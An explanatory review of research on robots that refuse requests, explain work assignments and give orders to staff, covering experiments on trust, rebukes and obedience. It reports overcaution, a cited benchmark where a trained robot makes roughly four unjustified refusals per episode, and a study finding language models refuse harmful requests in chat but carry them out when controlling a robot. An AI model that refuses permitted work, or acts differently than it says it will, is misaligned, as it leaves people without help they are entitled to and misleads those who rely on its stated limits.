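Averaged over the scenes, all three fuller explanations did better than the bare refusal on every measure except sincerity, where only the combined explanation was clearly better. But the best reason depended on the scene. In the office, people trusted the robot more, and felt they understood it better, when it mentioned Riley's rank than when it mentioned the workplace.

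Wen and colleagues report the strength of this evidence as Bayes factors, which measure how many times more likely the data are under one hypothesis than under another. For trust in the office robot's reliability, the Bayes factor comparing role and contextual explanations was about 205, so the ratings were about 205 times more likely if the two explanations differ in their effect than if they don't. A modest but consistent difference can produce a large Bayes factor, so this doesn't mean the role explanation was 205 times better. To get the odds that the difference is real, a reader has to multiply the Bayes factor by the odds she would have given beforehand. Someone who thought the odds were ten to one against any difference should now put them at about twenty to one in favour. For confidence in understanding, the Bayes factor was about 20, which would bring the same person only to about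 two to one in favour.

The result was the opposite for the robot teacher, where mentioning the exam produced more trust in the robot's reliability than mentioning its role (a Bayes factor of about 33). In the machine shop, either reason worked. In the conference room, the reasons made little difference except to how well people felt they understood the robot.

Wen and colleagues rejected the explanation that people dislike a robot that uses a superior position to refuse them, because viewers were happy with the robot teacher when it mentioned both its role and the exam. A simpler explanation is that each scene had one fact that made sense of the refusal. In the workplace, that fact was that Riley outranks the robot. A listener can't tell this from "I'm in the workplace", and people pass on jobs in workplaces all day. In the classroom, it was that the student was sitting an exam. Without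 knowing that, a listener would find "I'm your teacher" a strange reason for not answering a question, since answering questions is a large part of a teacher's job.

This account fits the results well, but the experiment can't confirm it. Each role appeared in only one scene, so nobody can separate the effect of being a subordinate from the effect of this particular request about the trash. Some requests were also worse than others, since hiding a meeting from a friend is more obviously wrong than fetching a toolbox. The viewers also started out knowing nothing about the characters' roles. Riley's real colleagues would know that Riley is a supervisor, so they would learn less from the role explanation, although they might not know that the robot counts as Riley's subordinate.

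The ratings also don't show whether people trusted the robot when they should have. If Riley had moved to another team on Monday and nobody had updated the knowledge base, the role explanation would probably have sounded just as convincing. But a colleague who heard it could point out that Riley is no longer the robot's supervisor, and someone could fix the record. I think this is a better argument for giving reasons than the higher ratings are.

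### When a true reason misleads

A robot's reason for refusing can be accurate and still give people the wrong idea. If the robot teacher refuses because "you are my student", a listener may infer that a robot without that role could give the answer. Wen and colleagues think this may be partly why viewers disliked the reply. They also imagine a robot that refuses to steal something because the trip would be noisy during quiet hours. The person asking would reasonably conclude that the theft would be acceptable at another time.

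They suggest that robots check for such implications before speaking. With their software, a robot could delete the fact it is about to mention from a copy of its knowledge base, then run the norm check again. If the check still returned a prohibition, such as one against stealing, the robot's reason would be incomplete. The method fails where nobody has written the broader norm. With the teacher relationship deleted, the check on the exam request would return nothing, because the only stored norm about exams applies to teachers.

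Practical reasons can mislead in the same way. Suppose someone asks a robot to tell Riley to take out the trash while the robot is stuck on its charging dock. "I can't get to Riley" is true, but it may lead the person to send a different robot. In *Stealing Is Wrong... and Too Hard to Pull Off Successfully*, Hanson, Briggs and colleagues tested which reasons people prefer when a request is both wrong and difficult. In their videos, someone tells a small robot to push, drop or throw a cup onto a sleeping woman. The cup is empty or contains water or hot coffee. Each of the 97 participants saw three of these requests and chose among four replies to each.

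| Reply | Times chosen, out of 291 |
|---|---|
| Moral reason only | 132 |
| Moral and practical reasons | 126 |
| No reason | 20 |
| Practical reason only | 13 |

The choices hardly changed with the contents of the cup or the difficulty of the action. People who wanted both reasons often said that users should know what the robot can do. One who wanted only the moral reason objected that the robot's throwing ability "should not be the decisive factor". But the researchers had told participants at the start what the robot could do. Staff who don't know this might find the practical reason more useful.

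A robot that asks which phone to break can imply that it is willing to break one. *Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests* (Jackson and Williams, 2020) describes a way to avoid this, in which the robot simulates each possible meaning of an unclear request before it replies. If several meanings are acceptable, it asks only about those. If just one is acceptable, it says it will assume that one. If none is acceptable, it refuses and explains why.

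They tested the last case with 80 people, who watched a video of a man alone in an office asking a robot to steal the cash box as his bonus. In one version the robot asked whether he meant the green box or the red one, and in the other it refused to steal either. People who saw the refusal thought the theft less permissible (a Bayes factor of about 19) and found the robot's reply far more appropriate. Likewise, if someone asks a robot in Riley's office to put a supervisor on trash duty, it should not reply "which supervisor?"

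### How firmly to say it

Designers also have to choose whether a robot's wording appeals to a rule or to a role. A robot could remind a packer that she is obliged to check each label, or that a good packer checks each label. Confucian role ethics suggests that the second wording should encourage people to reflect on what kind of colleague they are.

*Comparing Strategies for Robot Communication of Role-Grounded Moral Norms* (Wen, Kim and colleagues, 2021) tested whether a robot should appeal to people's duty or to their role when reminding them to do a task well. In the experiment, 316 online workers counted the words "a", "an" and "the" in passages of text. Between two passages, a robot on video told some of them that they were obliged to provide good data if they accepted payment. It told others that "a good paid research participant" provides good data, and gave a third group no reminder.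 The role wording improved accuracy in only one of the four procedures tested, in which people filled in a questionnaire about their attitudes straight after the reminder.

Perhaps the questionnaire had made them think about what the robot said. Wen, Kim and colleagues, in *On Further Reflection... Moral Reflections Enhance Robotic Moral Persuasive Capability*, tested this by having half of 119 participants write about the reminder for at least six minutes. Those who wrote made about 3.6 fewer errors on the second passage than on the first, compared with 0.2 fewer for the rest. The reminder's wording didn't seem to matter, as the data were about five times more likely if it had no effect than if it had one. An employer could therefore choose whichever wording is clearer. Reflection is harder to use at work, since few warehouses would stop a packer for six minutes after each reminder. The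 study also had no group that spent six minutes writing about something else, so a rest from counting might explain some of the improvement.

A robot could go further and tell people off. Suppose a shift lead tells a robot to give all the heavy lifts to a packer who complained about his hours. The robot could say that it can't assign the lifts that way, or it could say, "You're punishing him for complaining, and you should be ashamed of that." *Blame-Laden Moral Rebukes and the Morally Competent Robot* (Zhu, Williams and colleagues, 2020) defends rebukes of the second kind, even when they are impolite. The paper argues that a robot's response to wrongdoing can strengthen or weaken the norms of the people around it, and it cites research in which polite, indirect requests could seem weak when the matter was serious. In the Confucian tradition, blame can also awaken a sense of shame that helps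 people improve. The paper adds that a robot should give a rebuke before the wrong is done, and only if it is likely to make the person reflect.

The paper acknowledges that rebukes may not work upwards, such as from a son to his father. This is a serious problem at work, because the people with the most power to misuse a robot are usually its superiors. A rebuke also goes further than an objection. A robot can tell the shift lead that the firm forbids retaliation, but it has no standing to make him feel ashamed if blaming people requires being answerable oneself. The paper gives a philosophical case for rebukes, but no experimental evidence that a robot's blame makes anyone better.

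People seem to like robots to be direct. Mott, Smith and colleagues, in *We Don't Ask Such Things*, showed 200 people videos in which a worker waits for a teammate to leave the room, then asks their robot to do something wrong. The requests ranged from tampering with the teammate's pay to playing a prank. The robot replied in one of four styles, which participants rated from 1 to 7.

| Style of reply | Appropriate | Likely to be effective |
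|---|---|---|
| Formal and apologetic, citing rules | 6.1 | 5.1 |
| Blunt | 5.8 | 5.2 |
| Chummy and informal | 5.2 | 4.6 |
| Hinting | 5.1 | 4.1 |

One participant complained that a hint left it unclear whether the robot meant yes or no. Mott and colleagues recommend blunt replies to wrongs that make people lose money or marks, and formal replies to wrongs that hurt feelings. Their results support being direct but not matching style to offence in this way, because they found evidence against the idea that particular styles seemed more proportionate for particular offences.

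Some participants cared more about the robot's power than about how polite it was. They wanted to know whether it had authority over the team and whether it would report the request to a supervisor. A gentle refusal is harsher than a blunt one if the robot sends a record of it to the personnel department and keeps no record of the blunt one. Staff therefore need to know whether the robot they are talking to records and reports its refusals.

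Wen and Williams (2022), in *Hidden Complexities in the Computational Modeling of Proportionality*, show how hard it is to calculate the right degree of harshness. They start with a deliberately simple formula, which adds up the effects of a reply on everyone who hears it, including the offender:

```
value = Σ ( |Sa − Si| − |Sa − Sc| ) − Σ ( Ii × F )
```

Sa is how serious the offence really is, Si is how serious listener i thinks it is, and Sc is how serious the reply makes it sound. The first sum therefore rewards the robot for correcting people's views. F is how much the reply threatens the offender's image, and Ii is how much he cares about his image in front of listener i.

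Suppose the shift lead's request has a seriousness of 8, but he thinks it is a 2. A firm reply conveys 8 and has an F of 4, while a gentle one conveys 5 and has an F of 2. If he is alone and his self-image has a weight of 1, the firm reply scores 6 − 4 = 2 and the gentle one scores 3 − 2 = 1. Now suppose a packer is listening who already thinks the request is an 8, and the shift lead's image in front of her has a weight of 3. The firm reply loses another 12 points and ends at −10, while the gentle one loses 9 and ends at −8, so the gentle reply now scores higher. The robot might do best to refuse briefly and explain later in private.

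These numbers are invented, and a robot would struggle to find real ones. Wen and Williams also point out that the victim may not want a robot to speak for him, and that other listeners may be embarrassed because they have done the same thing. Some loss of face may even be useful. Wen and Williams also worry that robots that call out wrongdoing could become tools of surveillance.

### What the person can do next

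Someone whose request is refused usually still needs to get the job done. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* describes chatbot research in which people found brief refusals more frustrating and less useful than replies that gave information or suggested an alternative.

*You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) also cites a finding that language models tend to refuse to help people get round rules, whether or not they are fair. If a packer asks how to avoid a ban on toilet breaks, the name of someone who can change the ban may help her more than a clear explanation of it.

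*When Robots Say No* (2025), a benchmark for robots that refuse unsafe commands, calls a refusal constructive if it proposes a safer alternative. In the office, the robot could offer to put the trash on the list of chores or ask Riley for help. The benchmark's simulations also suggest that safer robots will have more refusals to explain. A simple rule of refusing risky commands left an unsafe rate of 25.8%, and a trained system cut this to 0.5%. But the trained system refused about 19 times per episode, compared with 11 under the simple rule, and a smaller share of its refusals were justified. That works out to roughly four unjustified refusals per episode instead of one.

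People therefore need a way to overrule the robot when it is wrong. *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (2026) proposes a chain of command that lets the person who gave an instruction override the robot's objection. This could work when the robot has misjudged a risk to itself, but it would defeat the purpose of the rule about Riley. There, the robot refuses because the person asking has no authority over Riley, so it should direct that person to Riley, or to Dana, who manages Riley.

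Explanations also help little if the robot doesn't follow the rules it describes. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (2026) compared how often language models refused requests in text with how often they refused when controlling a robot. Six models refused 72% of the time in text, but only 18% in 612 trials with a physical robot. GPT-5.6 Sol refused every text request and GPT-6 Sol refused 76%, yet neither refused once in their 201 physical trials. Before telling staff what a robot will refuse to do, an employer should therefore test it on the job rather than rely on its answers to questions.

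### "Why me and not her?"

A robot that assigns work has to explain its orders as well as its refusals. A worker it sends to unload a truck wants to know why the robot chose her instead of a colleague, since she probably already knows why trucks need unloading. Answering her takes a contrastive explanation, which compares the robot's decision with a particular alternative, called the foil.

A robot can most easily explain why it didn't choose an alternative when that alternative is impossible. *CE-MRS* (2024) describes software for people who check plans for teams of robots. The person proposes a different allocation of tasks, and the software works out the resulting schedule and routes. It can then show that a robot lacks a necessary ability, that the tasks would happen in the wrong order, or that there is no usable route. Similarly, if a picker asks why a warehouse robot didn't give a task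 to her colleague, it could tell her that the colleague isn't licensed to drive the forklift.

The choice is harder to explain when the colleague could do the job. Zahedi, Sengupta and Kambhampati (2020), in *Why didn't you allocate this task to them?*, propose that the software simulate a negotiation among the workers to find an allocation that everyone would accept because holding out would leave them worse off. If a worker objects and suggests a different allocation, the software shows her where a negotiation starting from that allocation would lead.

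Suppose two pickers, Mia and Kate, have to finish two extra jobs before their shift ends. The table shows how many minutes each job would take each picker.

| Job | Mia | Kate |
|---|---|---|
| Unload the truck | 40 | 90 |
| Relabel the returns | 50 | 30 |

The robot gives Mia the truck and Kate the returns. Mia assumes that Kate could unload the truck as fast as she can, and asks why Kate can't do both jobs. The explanation has three steps:

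1. Both jobs would take Kate 120 minutes, because the truck alone would take her 90.
2. Kate would reject that. Apart from the robot's original plan, the other options are to swap the jobs, which would take her 90 minutes, or to leave both to Mia, which would take her none.
3. Those options would take Mia 50 or 90 minutes. She is better off with the 40 minutes she has now.

Zahedi and colleagues tested explanations of this kind on 38 students, who imagined dividing the work in a restaurant kitchen and on a class project. Most thought the software's allocation was fair. Those who objected rated three explanations from 1 to 5. One was just a statement that the others wouldn't accept the alternative, one listed how burdensome every allocation would be for each person, and one showed the simulated negotiation.

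| Explanation | Kitchen: clear | Kitchen: convincing | Project: clear | Project: convincing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare statement | 4.5 | 2.3 | 4.4 | 2.8 |
| All the costs | 4.3 | 4.0 | 4.2 | 3.4 |
| Negotiation | 4.5 | 4.0 | 3.8 | 4.4 |

The bare statement was easy to understand but unconvincing, like the robot's bare refusal in the office. In a second study, 40 graduate students considered how to divide the work on a research paper. Those who objected saw only the negotiation, and found it understandable and moderately convincing. These results are encouraging, but they come from small groups of students who didn't have to do any of the work. Only the objectors rated the explanations, so the averages come from even fewer people.

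Zahedi and colleagues also simulated workers with mistaken beliefs about each other. Workers who underestimated how long their colleagues took to do jobs objected more and needed longer explanations. Those who overestimated it had no better alternative to suggest, so they needed no explanation. A manager therefore shouldn't treat silence as proof that an allocation is fair, since some people may be quiet because they think their colleagues' jobs take longer than they do.

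The explanation to Mia reduces Kate's privacy, because it reveals that Kate needs 90 minutes to unload a truck. If the reason is a bad back, Kate may not want Mia to know. The negotiation reveals less than a full list of task times would, but in a team of two it is hard to hide whose times they are. The robot could ask Kate first, or tell Mia only that a manager has checked the figures.

The figures may also be wrong. Zahedi and colleagues assume the software knows how much of a burden each task really is for each person, but Kate might exaggerate hers, or the firm might have timed her on a bad day. Minutes also leave out much of what people care about. *Encouraging Human Interaction with Robot Teams* (2022) points out that people who understand their task may still not want to do it, and considers measuring fairness by whether each team member travels the same distance. Mia may not find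 that fair if she covers the distance pushing a loaded trolley. The paper also suggests that people who watch a team care whether the work is fair to everyone, while people who take part look mainly at their own share. If so, the students who only imagined the work may have been easier to satisfy than Mia would be.

Even with perfect figures, the software compares only ways of dividing the two jobs between two people. Mia might think the truck could wait until morning, or that the firm should have brought in a third picker. The robot can't answer either objection by comparing her with Kate, so it should tell her who decided how many people would work the shift.

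## Whether people obey orders from robots

Mia may hear a full explanation and still leave the truck where it is. A firm that lets a robot assign work is relying on most people to do what the robot tells them. Experiments suggest that many people follow a robot's orders even when they would rather not, but that more people follow the same orders from a person.

### Dull work for a robot supervisor

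In *Comparing obedience and efficiency in tedious task performance*, Maj, Grzyb and colleagues (2025) had people do a boring job supervised by either a humanoid robot or a human. Of the people supervised by the robot, 63% obeyed, compared with 75% of those supervised by the human. People also worked more slowly and less effectively for the robot. According to SWPS University in Poland, where the researchers work, they randomly assigned each participant to a human or to the robot, Pepper, and had them change the extensions of computer files. If someone seemed reluctant, for instance by pausing for more than ten seconds, the supervisor urged them to continue. On average, people changed 355 files for the human and 224 for the robot.

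People changed 37% fewer files under the robot than under the human, and disobedience explains only part of that drop. Even if the people who disobeyed had changed no files at all, the difference in obedience would explain a drop of only 16%. An employer who counted only refusals would therefore miss much of the lost work. It is harder to say how much slower people were. The university gives averages of 82 seconds per file under the robot and 23 under the human, but at 82 seconds each, 224 files would take more than five hours. A few very slow workers may have pulled up the average, so the file counts are probably a better guide.

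A robot supervisor can sometimes get more effort out of people. The World Economic Forum's *Having a 'mean' robot as your boss might improve your performance* (2018) describes an experiment with the Stroop task, in which people name the ink colour of a word that spells a colour. Volunteers did no better than before when a pleasant robot watched them, but improved notably when the robot was unfriendly. This improvement was about as large as in earlier experiments with human supervisors. The Stroop task is short and needs concentration, so alertness helps, but it may help much less with long, repetitive work such as going through hundreds of files.

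Maj and colleagues repeated and extended the University of Manitoba's file-renaming experiment, which Cormier, Newman and colleagues (2013) reported in *Would You Do as a Robot Commands?*. In the Manitoba experiment, 46% of participants supervised by a small robot kept working for the full 80 minutes, compared with 86% of those supervised by an actor in a lab coat. The files came in batches of 10, 50, 100, 500, 1,000 and 5,000, and nobody told the participants how many batches there would be. If they tried to quit, the supervisor went through four prompts, from "Please continue. We need more data" to "The experiment requires that you continue," and they could stop if they still insisted.

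Young and Cormier, writing for the World Economic Forum, say they had expected people to ignore the robot, a 58-centimetre Nao with a childlike voice. Instead, participants argued with it and proposed compromises. Some said afterwards that they carried on even though they had thought it might be broken.

Geiskkovitch, Seo and colleagues (2016), in *Please Continue, We Need More Data*, compared the Nao with two machines that look nothing like a person.

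| Experiment | Supervisor | Obeyed |
|---|---|---|
| Geiskkovitch and colleagues | Human | 86% |
| | Nao, a small humanoid | 46% |
| | Disc-shaped robot | 38% |
| | Computer server with lights and sounds | 50% |
| Maj and colleagues | Human | 75% |
| | Pepper, a humanoid | 63% |

Geiskkovitch and colleagues found no effect of the robot's body on obedience, and suggested that people's view of its authority may matter more. But this is weak evidence that bodies make no difference, because one round of these experiments divided 32 people among three machines. One or two people deciding differently could have changed a machine's result by ten or twenty percentage points. The two human supervisors also got different results, so it is risky to conclude that Pepper is more commanding than Nao.

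People also obey human supervisors more than robots when the work is harder. In another pair of experiments, a human or robot coach urged people to keep searching blurry radar images for military targets after they wanted to stop. Civilians continued for about 21 minutes with a human coach and for less than 10 with a robot. Military cadets continued for about 28 minutes with a human and for 8 to 11 with a robot. Military training may have made the cadets more obedient to people, but it does not seem to have made them more obedient to robots.

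### Whom the participants were obeying

These figures may exaggerate how much people obey robots, because participants also knew that researchers wanted them to continue. The Manitoba researchers had asked for as much data as possible and said they were helping an engineering department test the robot's artificial intelligence. IEEE Spectrum's *Study suggests that you will obey your future robot boss* quotes their warning about "deflection", in which participants treat a human as the real authority behind the robot. A participant who kept renaming files because they thought the scientists needed the data was deferring to the scientists, even though the robot gave the orders.

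Geiskkovitch and colleagues also found no evidence that obedience depended on whether the robot seemed autonomous or remotely controlled. One would expect this if people were deferring to the researchers in both cases, but a small experiment could easily miss a real difference.

Deflection is a flaw in an experiment meant to test whether a robot can command people by itself. It should worry an employer less, because a robot's authority at work has to come from the firm anyway. A picker who goes to aisle 12 because the company told her to follow the robot is deferring to the company, which has the authority to direct her. In the Manitoba experiment, by contrast, the scientists had told people they could leave, so anyone who stayed for the scientists' sake was obeying an order the scientists hadn't given.

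Employers could learn more from an experiment that varied who, if anyone, endorsed the robot's instructions. For example, a named manager could endorse them to half the staff, while the other half heard them only from the robot.

Researchers can also reduce deflection by not recruiting participants. On two Sunday afternoons, one team placed a PR2, a large two-armed robot, in front of a main exit of a public building. It worked without an operator. When people approached, it told them that the exit was closed and to use another 30 metres away. If they kept coming, it spread its arms and raised its torso, but left enough room for them to walk past. Of the 48 people who met it, 29 (60%) used the other exit.

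In a milder version of the experiment, the robot held a sign and spoke but made no threatening movements, and 29 of 37 people (78%) complied. The difference in compliance could easily be due to chance or to the sign, but it gives employers no reason to think that people would obey a more forceful robot more often.

Even with no researcher in sight, some people may have complied for reasons other than obedience. Anyone who believed the statement "This exit is closed" had a good reason to use the other door, whether or not they thought the robot had the right to send them there. The detour was also short, and fewer people might have complied with a longer one.

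### Rank, manner and height

Putting a robot in charge can make it less persuasive. The University of Toronto describes an experiment by Shane Saunderson and Goldie Nejat in which a Pepper robot tried to influence the answers of 32 volunteers doing simple tasks, such as memorising a sequence of items. Some volunteers dealt only with Pepper, which acted as the experimenter. For the others, Saunderson was the experimenter and Pepper assisted him. Everyone did the tasks twice, once with Pepper offering money for correct answers and once with it imposing penalties for wrong ones.

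Pepper was generally less persuasive as the experimenter than as a helper, and men seemed particularly resistant to it in the senior role. Saunderson suggests that people may not see a robot as a legitimate authority, or may feel that it threatens their status. Even so, most people who had Pepper as the experimenter were following its hints by the end, according to Popular Science's *Do we trust robots enough to put them in charge?*

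The helper robot came with a human experimenter and the robot in charge did not, so people may have trusted the helper partly because a person seemed to vouch for it. Pepper was also giving advice, in the form of hints, rather than orders, and a worker might resent a boss who questions her memory but still go where that boss sends her.

McClurg (2025), in *Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality*, reviews earlier research on robot authority and calls the results mixed. Sembroski and colleagues found that people were more likely to comply with a robot when they thought it had more authority than the experimenter. Hou and colleagues had people work with a human and a robot, and found that whichever had authority influenced them more. Jois and Wagner found that people were less likely to comply with punishments from a robot. Staff who take work instructions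 from a robot may therefore not accept discipline from it.

How a robot speaks can also affect whether people obey it. McClurg cites studies in which people complied more when a robot used negative instead of positive language, or made threats instead of offering rewards. Other researchers found no clear difference between a playful and a factual tone. Employers should be wary of using the first two results, because a robot that gets a picker to unload a truck by sounding threatening hasn't given her a better reason to do it.

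*A Matter of Height* reports that people complied more with a shorter version of a robot that looks like a service table, although people tend to comply more with taller humans. Forty-four students did a short computer task, after which a researcher told them the experiment was over and left to arrange their course credits. The robot then rolled in carrying a tablet with an invitation to answer 300 more questions. It was 95 centimetres tall for half the students and 132 for the rest. Similar numbers picked up the tablet (17 of 22 with the short robot and 15 of 22 with the tall one), but students who met the short robot answered more questions.

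This was a request to volunteer, and students could stop after every 25 questions, so a short robot may have no advantage when it gives orders. Height may also have a different effect when a robot speaks for a person. *A Matter of Height* cites research on telepresence robots, which let someone elsewhere talk to people through a screen on wheels. When the robot was shorter than the person it faced, its operator had less authority in the conversation. If Dana uses a short robot to give Riley an order, she might seem to have less authority.

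In an emergency, people may obey a robot too readily. Schneier on Security's *People Trust Robots, Even When They Don't Inspire Trust* (2016) describes an experiment with 42 volunteers and a robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot". On the way to a conference room, the robot led some of them into the wrong room and drove in circles. For others it stopped, and an experimenter said it had broken down. As the title suggests, people were still willing to trust it. A factory that teaches staff to obey a robot's "stop" therefore also needs to teach them how to recognise a faulty robot.

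### What a real job might change

The Manitoba sessions lasted 80 minutes at most, and the participants' livelihoods didn't depend on them. An employee has to work with the robot again the next day and may suspect that it reports refusals to her manager, which would probably make her more likely to comply. But over several months she could learn which of its orders nobody checks, and the novelty of arguing with a robot would wear off. A short experiment can't show which of these effects would be stronger.

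Researchers can't easily make the stakes more realistic, because it would be wrong to threaten people's real jobs to see whether they obey. The Manitoba team based its procedure on Stanley Milgram's 1960s experiments, in which an experimenter pressed people to give a stranger what they believed were electric shocks. The team replaced the shocks with dull work, which is kinder to participants and closer to an ordinary job. But someone who obeys an order to do a dull task might still refuse one that would hurt their back or cost them a day's pay.

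Many of the robots also had a human operator. In Manitoba, an operator in the next room controlled Nao's speech and gestures and improvised some of its replies. A light on the robot's chest blinked to suggest it was thinking, which gave the operator time to respond. Hidden researchers also steered the service table and the emergency guide. The participants were therefore responding to human decisions about what the robot should say or where it should go, even when they believed they were dealing with a machine.

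An employer could now build a robot much closer to the one those participants thought they had met. Current language models can argue, and Claude has already managed a store's staff. It is less clear whether people would obey such a robot at the rates found in 2013, because most of the participants had probably never argued with a machine that could reply. People who use chatbots every day may find it easier to refuse one, or they may be used to doing what it suggests.

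### Orders to wrong someone else

Renaming files is tedious but harms nobody else. An employee ordered to treat a colleague unfairly has a moral reason to refuse, and it would be reassuring if people were especially willing to refuse such orders from a machine.

In *Obedience to robot. Humanoid robot as an experimenter in Milgram paradigm*, Grzyb, Maj and Doliński (2023) repeated Milgram's procedure with a robot giving the orders. Whether a robot or a human was in charge, 90% of participants went on to the last switch on the shock machine. Because nearly everyone obeyed the human, the experiment could not easily show that a robot has more influence, and it might also have missed a robot having slightly less. Some participants may also have doubted that the shocks were real, or assumed that the researchers would not let anyone get hurt.

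Four online experiments with a total of 1,701 people used an order that could plausibly come up in an office. In the first, participants imagined that they were personnel officers deciding how much to cut the salary of Jamie, a single parent. After they had proposed a figure, a supervisor told them to cut it by $4,151, because single parents are likely to miss more days of work. The supervisor was either Alex, a senior human specialist, or an AI program called CompNet. The researchers then measured how far people moved towards the supervisor's figure:

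```
adherence = (final choice − first choice) / (instruction − first choice)
```

A score of 0 means the instruction had no effect, and a score of 1 means the person adopted it in full. The average was 0.31 for the human supervisor and 0.24 for the AI. If someone first proposed a cut of $1,000 for Jamie, an instruction with the average effect would raise it to about $1,977 if it came from the human and about $1,756 if it came from the AI. Jamie would lose about $220 less with the AI supervisor, but still much more than without the instruction.

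The last of the four experiments made the consequences seem real. Participants recommended a bonus for someone they believed was their partner in the study, and a human or AI supervisor told them to keep it low because the partner was a single parent. Participants again followed the human more closely than the AI.

To find out what the AI lacked, the researchers also described it as able to feel emotions and gave it a human-sounding voice, but this made no difference. When they described the human supervisor as short on compassion and foresight, however, people followed him no more than they followed the AI. In the first experiment, the gap between obedience to the human and to the AI was larger among people who said they generally obeyed their supervisors without question. As with the cadets, their habit of obedience seems to have been specific to people.

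Every supervisor in these experiments gave a discriminatory instruction, so the results can't show whether people were resisting the discrimination or just the AI. In *Employees adhere less to advice on moral behavior from artificial intelligence supervisors*, Xu, Zhao and Yu (2025) tested the opposite case, in which a supervisor encourages employees to do good. They asked people to imagine a company organising volunteering, a sponsored walk or a collection for a colleague in trouble. Participants said how much they would give, heard a recommendation from a human or AI supervisor, and then chose again. The table uses the same measure of adherence and includes the two experiments about single parents.

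| What the supervisor wanted | Human | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cut a single parent's pay | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| Give a single parent a low bonus | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| Volunteer for 416 hours a year | 0.67 | 0.34 |
| Walk 98,000 steps in a week for charity | 0.64 | 0.45 |
| Give 5,600 yuan to a team member in difficulty | 1.02 | 0.67 |
| Give 5,600 yuan towards a child's surgery | 0.72 | 0.47 |

The AI had about 75% as much influence as the human when it told people to discriminate, and 50% to 70% as much when it encouraged them to be generous. The experiments used different participants and tasks, so these ratios can't be compared precisely. But the results don't suggest that people resist an AI more when it tells them to do wrong.

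Xu and colleagues think that people follow an AI less than a human because they worry less about what it thinks of them. To test this, they told some participants that their supervisor would include a donation in a personal evaluation, and told others it would not. Participants who expected an evaluation followed the advice much more closely, with an average score of 0.61 against 0.26. They also followed the human supervisor clearly more than the AI. When the donation didn't count, that difference was not significant.

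Xu and colleagues also found that a more human-like AI had more influence. "Archie", which introduced itself in the first person, scored 0.62, compared with 0.42 for an AI described in the third person and 0.72 for a human. As Xu and colleagues acknowledge, all of these participants were imagining a job, so they could promise 416 hours without having to work them.

### Whether weaker obedience protects workers

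In the Manitoba experiment, people's weaker obedience to the robot protected them in a small way. Everyone was free to leave, and more than half of those with the robot stopped before the 80 minutes were up, compared with 14% of those with the human.

People may also have had good reason to resist some of the advice in the study by Xu and colleagues. Volunteering for 416 hours a year takes eight hours every weekend, and 5,600 yuan was more than half of the bonus that participants imagined receiving. In a pilot test, 50 people said that activities of this kind didn't seem coercive. But an employee who gives away half her bonus because her manager is grading her generosity has a fair complaint. If she would have given less in response to an AI's appeal, the AI's weaker influence may have left her freer to decide.

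People seem to take a machine's orders less seriously whether the orders are good or bad. Maj and colleagues gave people a harmless job, and they still did less of it for the robot. In a warehouse, a picker who takes a robot less seriously may ignore an unfair assignment, but she may also ignore a reminder that her forklift check is due. Taking robots less seriously is also not much use against a seriously wrongful order. If a robot tells a personnel officer to cut Jamie's pay for being a parent, the officer should refuse, because even a slightly smaller cut would be discrimination.

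Employers will be tempted to offset people's lower adherence to a robot's instructions by giving it a human name or reminding staff that it evaluates them. Xu and colleagues recommend human-like design to increase adherence, but also advise firms to limit an AI supervisor's authority in moral matters. Their experiments tested these methods only on charitable appeals. Fear of a bad evaluation could lead a personnel officer to cut Jamie's pay, just as it led participants to donate, so a firm that wants staff to take its robot more seriously should first make sure that they can safely refuse its instructions.

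## Who should divide the work between people and robots

A picker who can safely refuse a robot's instruction still has less say than one who helped to choose it. A firm can let the robot divide the work, let the staff divide it, or combine the two. Experiments have reached nearly opposite results on which arrangement people like best, partly because work is harder to divide well in some settings than in others.

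### A schedule for two people and a robot

Suppose Mia and Kate have five jobs to finish and a robot to help them. The robot can only fetch things, and nobody can build the display until its parts arrive. The table shows how many minutes each job would take.

| Job | Mia | Kate | Robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch the parts for a display | 15 | 15 | 10 |
| Build the display | 20 | 35 | – |
| Try out a new scanner | 10 | 20 | – |
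| Label the first batch of returns | 20 | 15 | – |
| Label the second batch of returns | 20 | 15 | – |

In the fastest plan, the robot fetches the parts while Mia tries out the scanner. The parts arrive after 10 minutes, and she finishes the display at minute 30. Kate labels both batches and also finishes at minute 30. The order of the tasks matters as well as who does them, because if Mia waited for the parts and left the scanner until last, she would finish at minute 40.

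No other division is as fast. The last four jobs take 60 minutes of work in total if the quicker person does each one, so two people need at least 30 minutes to finish them. Any other division takes more than 60 minutes of work, so at least one person has to work for more than 30. A scheduler that looks only for the earliest finish will therefore always give Kate all the labelling.

If Mia and Kate took one batch each, the best plan would take 40 minutes, with Mia building the display and Kate trying out the scanner. That is ten minutes longer than the fastest plan, and we can't tell from the table whether sharing the dull work is worth the extra time. Balancing their hours wouldn't help Kate, since she and Mia already work 30 minutes each in the fastest plan.

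Published schedulers have the same blind spot. Gombolay, Gutierrez and colleagues, in *Decision-Making Authority, Team Efficiency and Human Worker Satisfaction in Mixed Human-Robot Teams*, state the goal of theirs roughly like this:

```
minimise the largest value, over all agents a, of  Σ C(a, t) × A(a, t)
```

C(a, t) is the time that agent a needs for task t, and A(a, t) is 1 if that agent does the task and 0 if not. The formula keeps down the busiest agent's workload but doesn't account for what the work is like. A designer could add a rule that nobody labels two batches, but someone would first have to point out that labelling is dull, and Kate might not mind it.

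The times in the table may also result from earlier schedules. Perhaps Kate is slow at displays because Mia always builds them. If practice made Kate as fast as Mia at the display and the scanner, sharing the labels would add five minutes instead of ten. But a scheduler that chooses the fastest plan every day never gives her that practice.

### When people handed the job to the robot

Gombolay and colleagues tested a harder version of this problem with people. A participant, a PR2 robot and an assistant played by a researcher had to assemble a Lego model from eight kits of parts. Each kit had to be fetched and inspected before it could be built, and the robot could fetch kits but not build them. Two agents couldn't use the same inspection station at once, and the team had to finish building each kit within ten minutes of starting to fetch it. There are about 1.7 million ways to divide the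 eight fetching and eight building tasks among the team, not counting the order in which they are done.

Each of the 24 participants, recruited around a university campus, worked under three arrangements in an order that varied from person to person. The table gives the average times in seconds.

| Who divided the work | Planning | Assembly | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The participant | 315 | 582 | 897 |
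| The participant chose their own tasks and the robot divided the rest | 108 | 564 | 672 |
| The robot | 30 | 520 | 550 |

Letting the robot divide the work saved nearly six minutes compared with leaving the whole division to the participant, but more than 80% of that was planning time. Assembly was about 11% faster. This assembly saving was moderate, at a little under half the standard deviation of the savings across participants.

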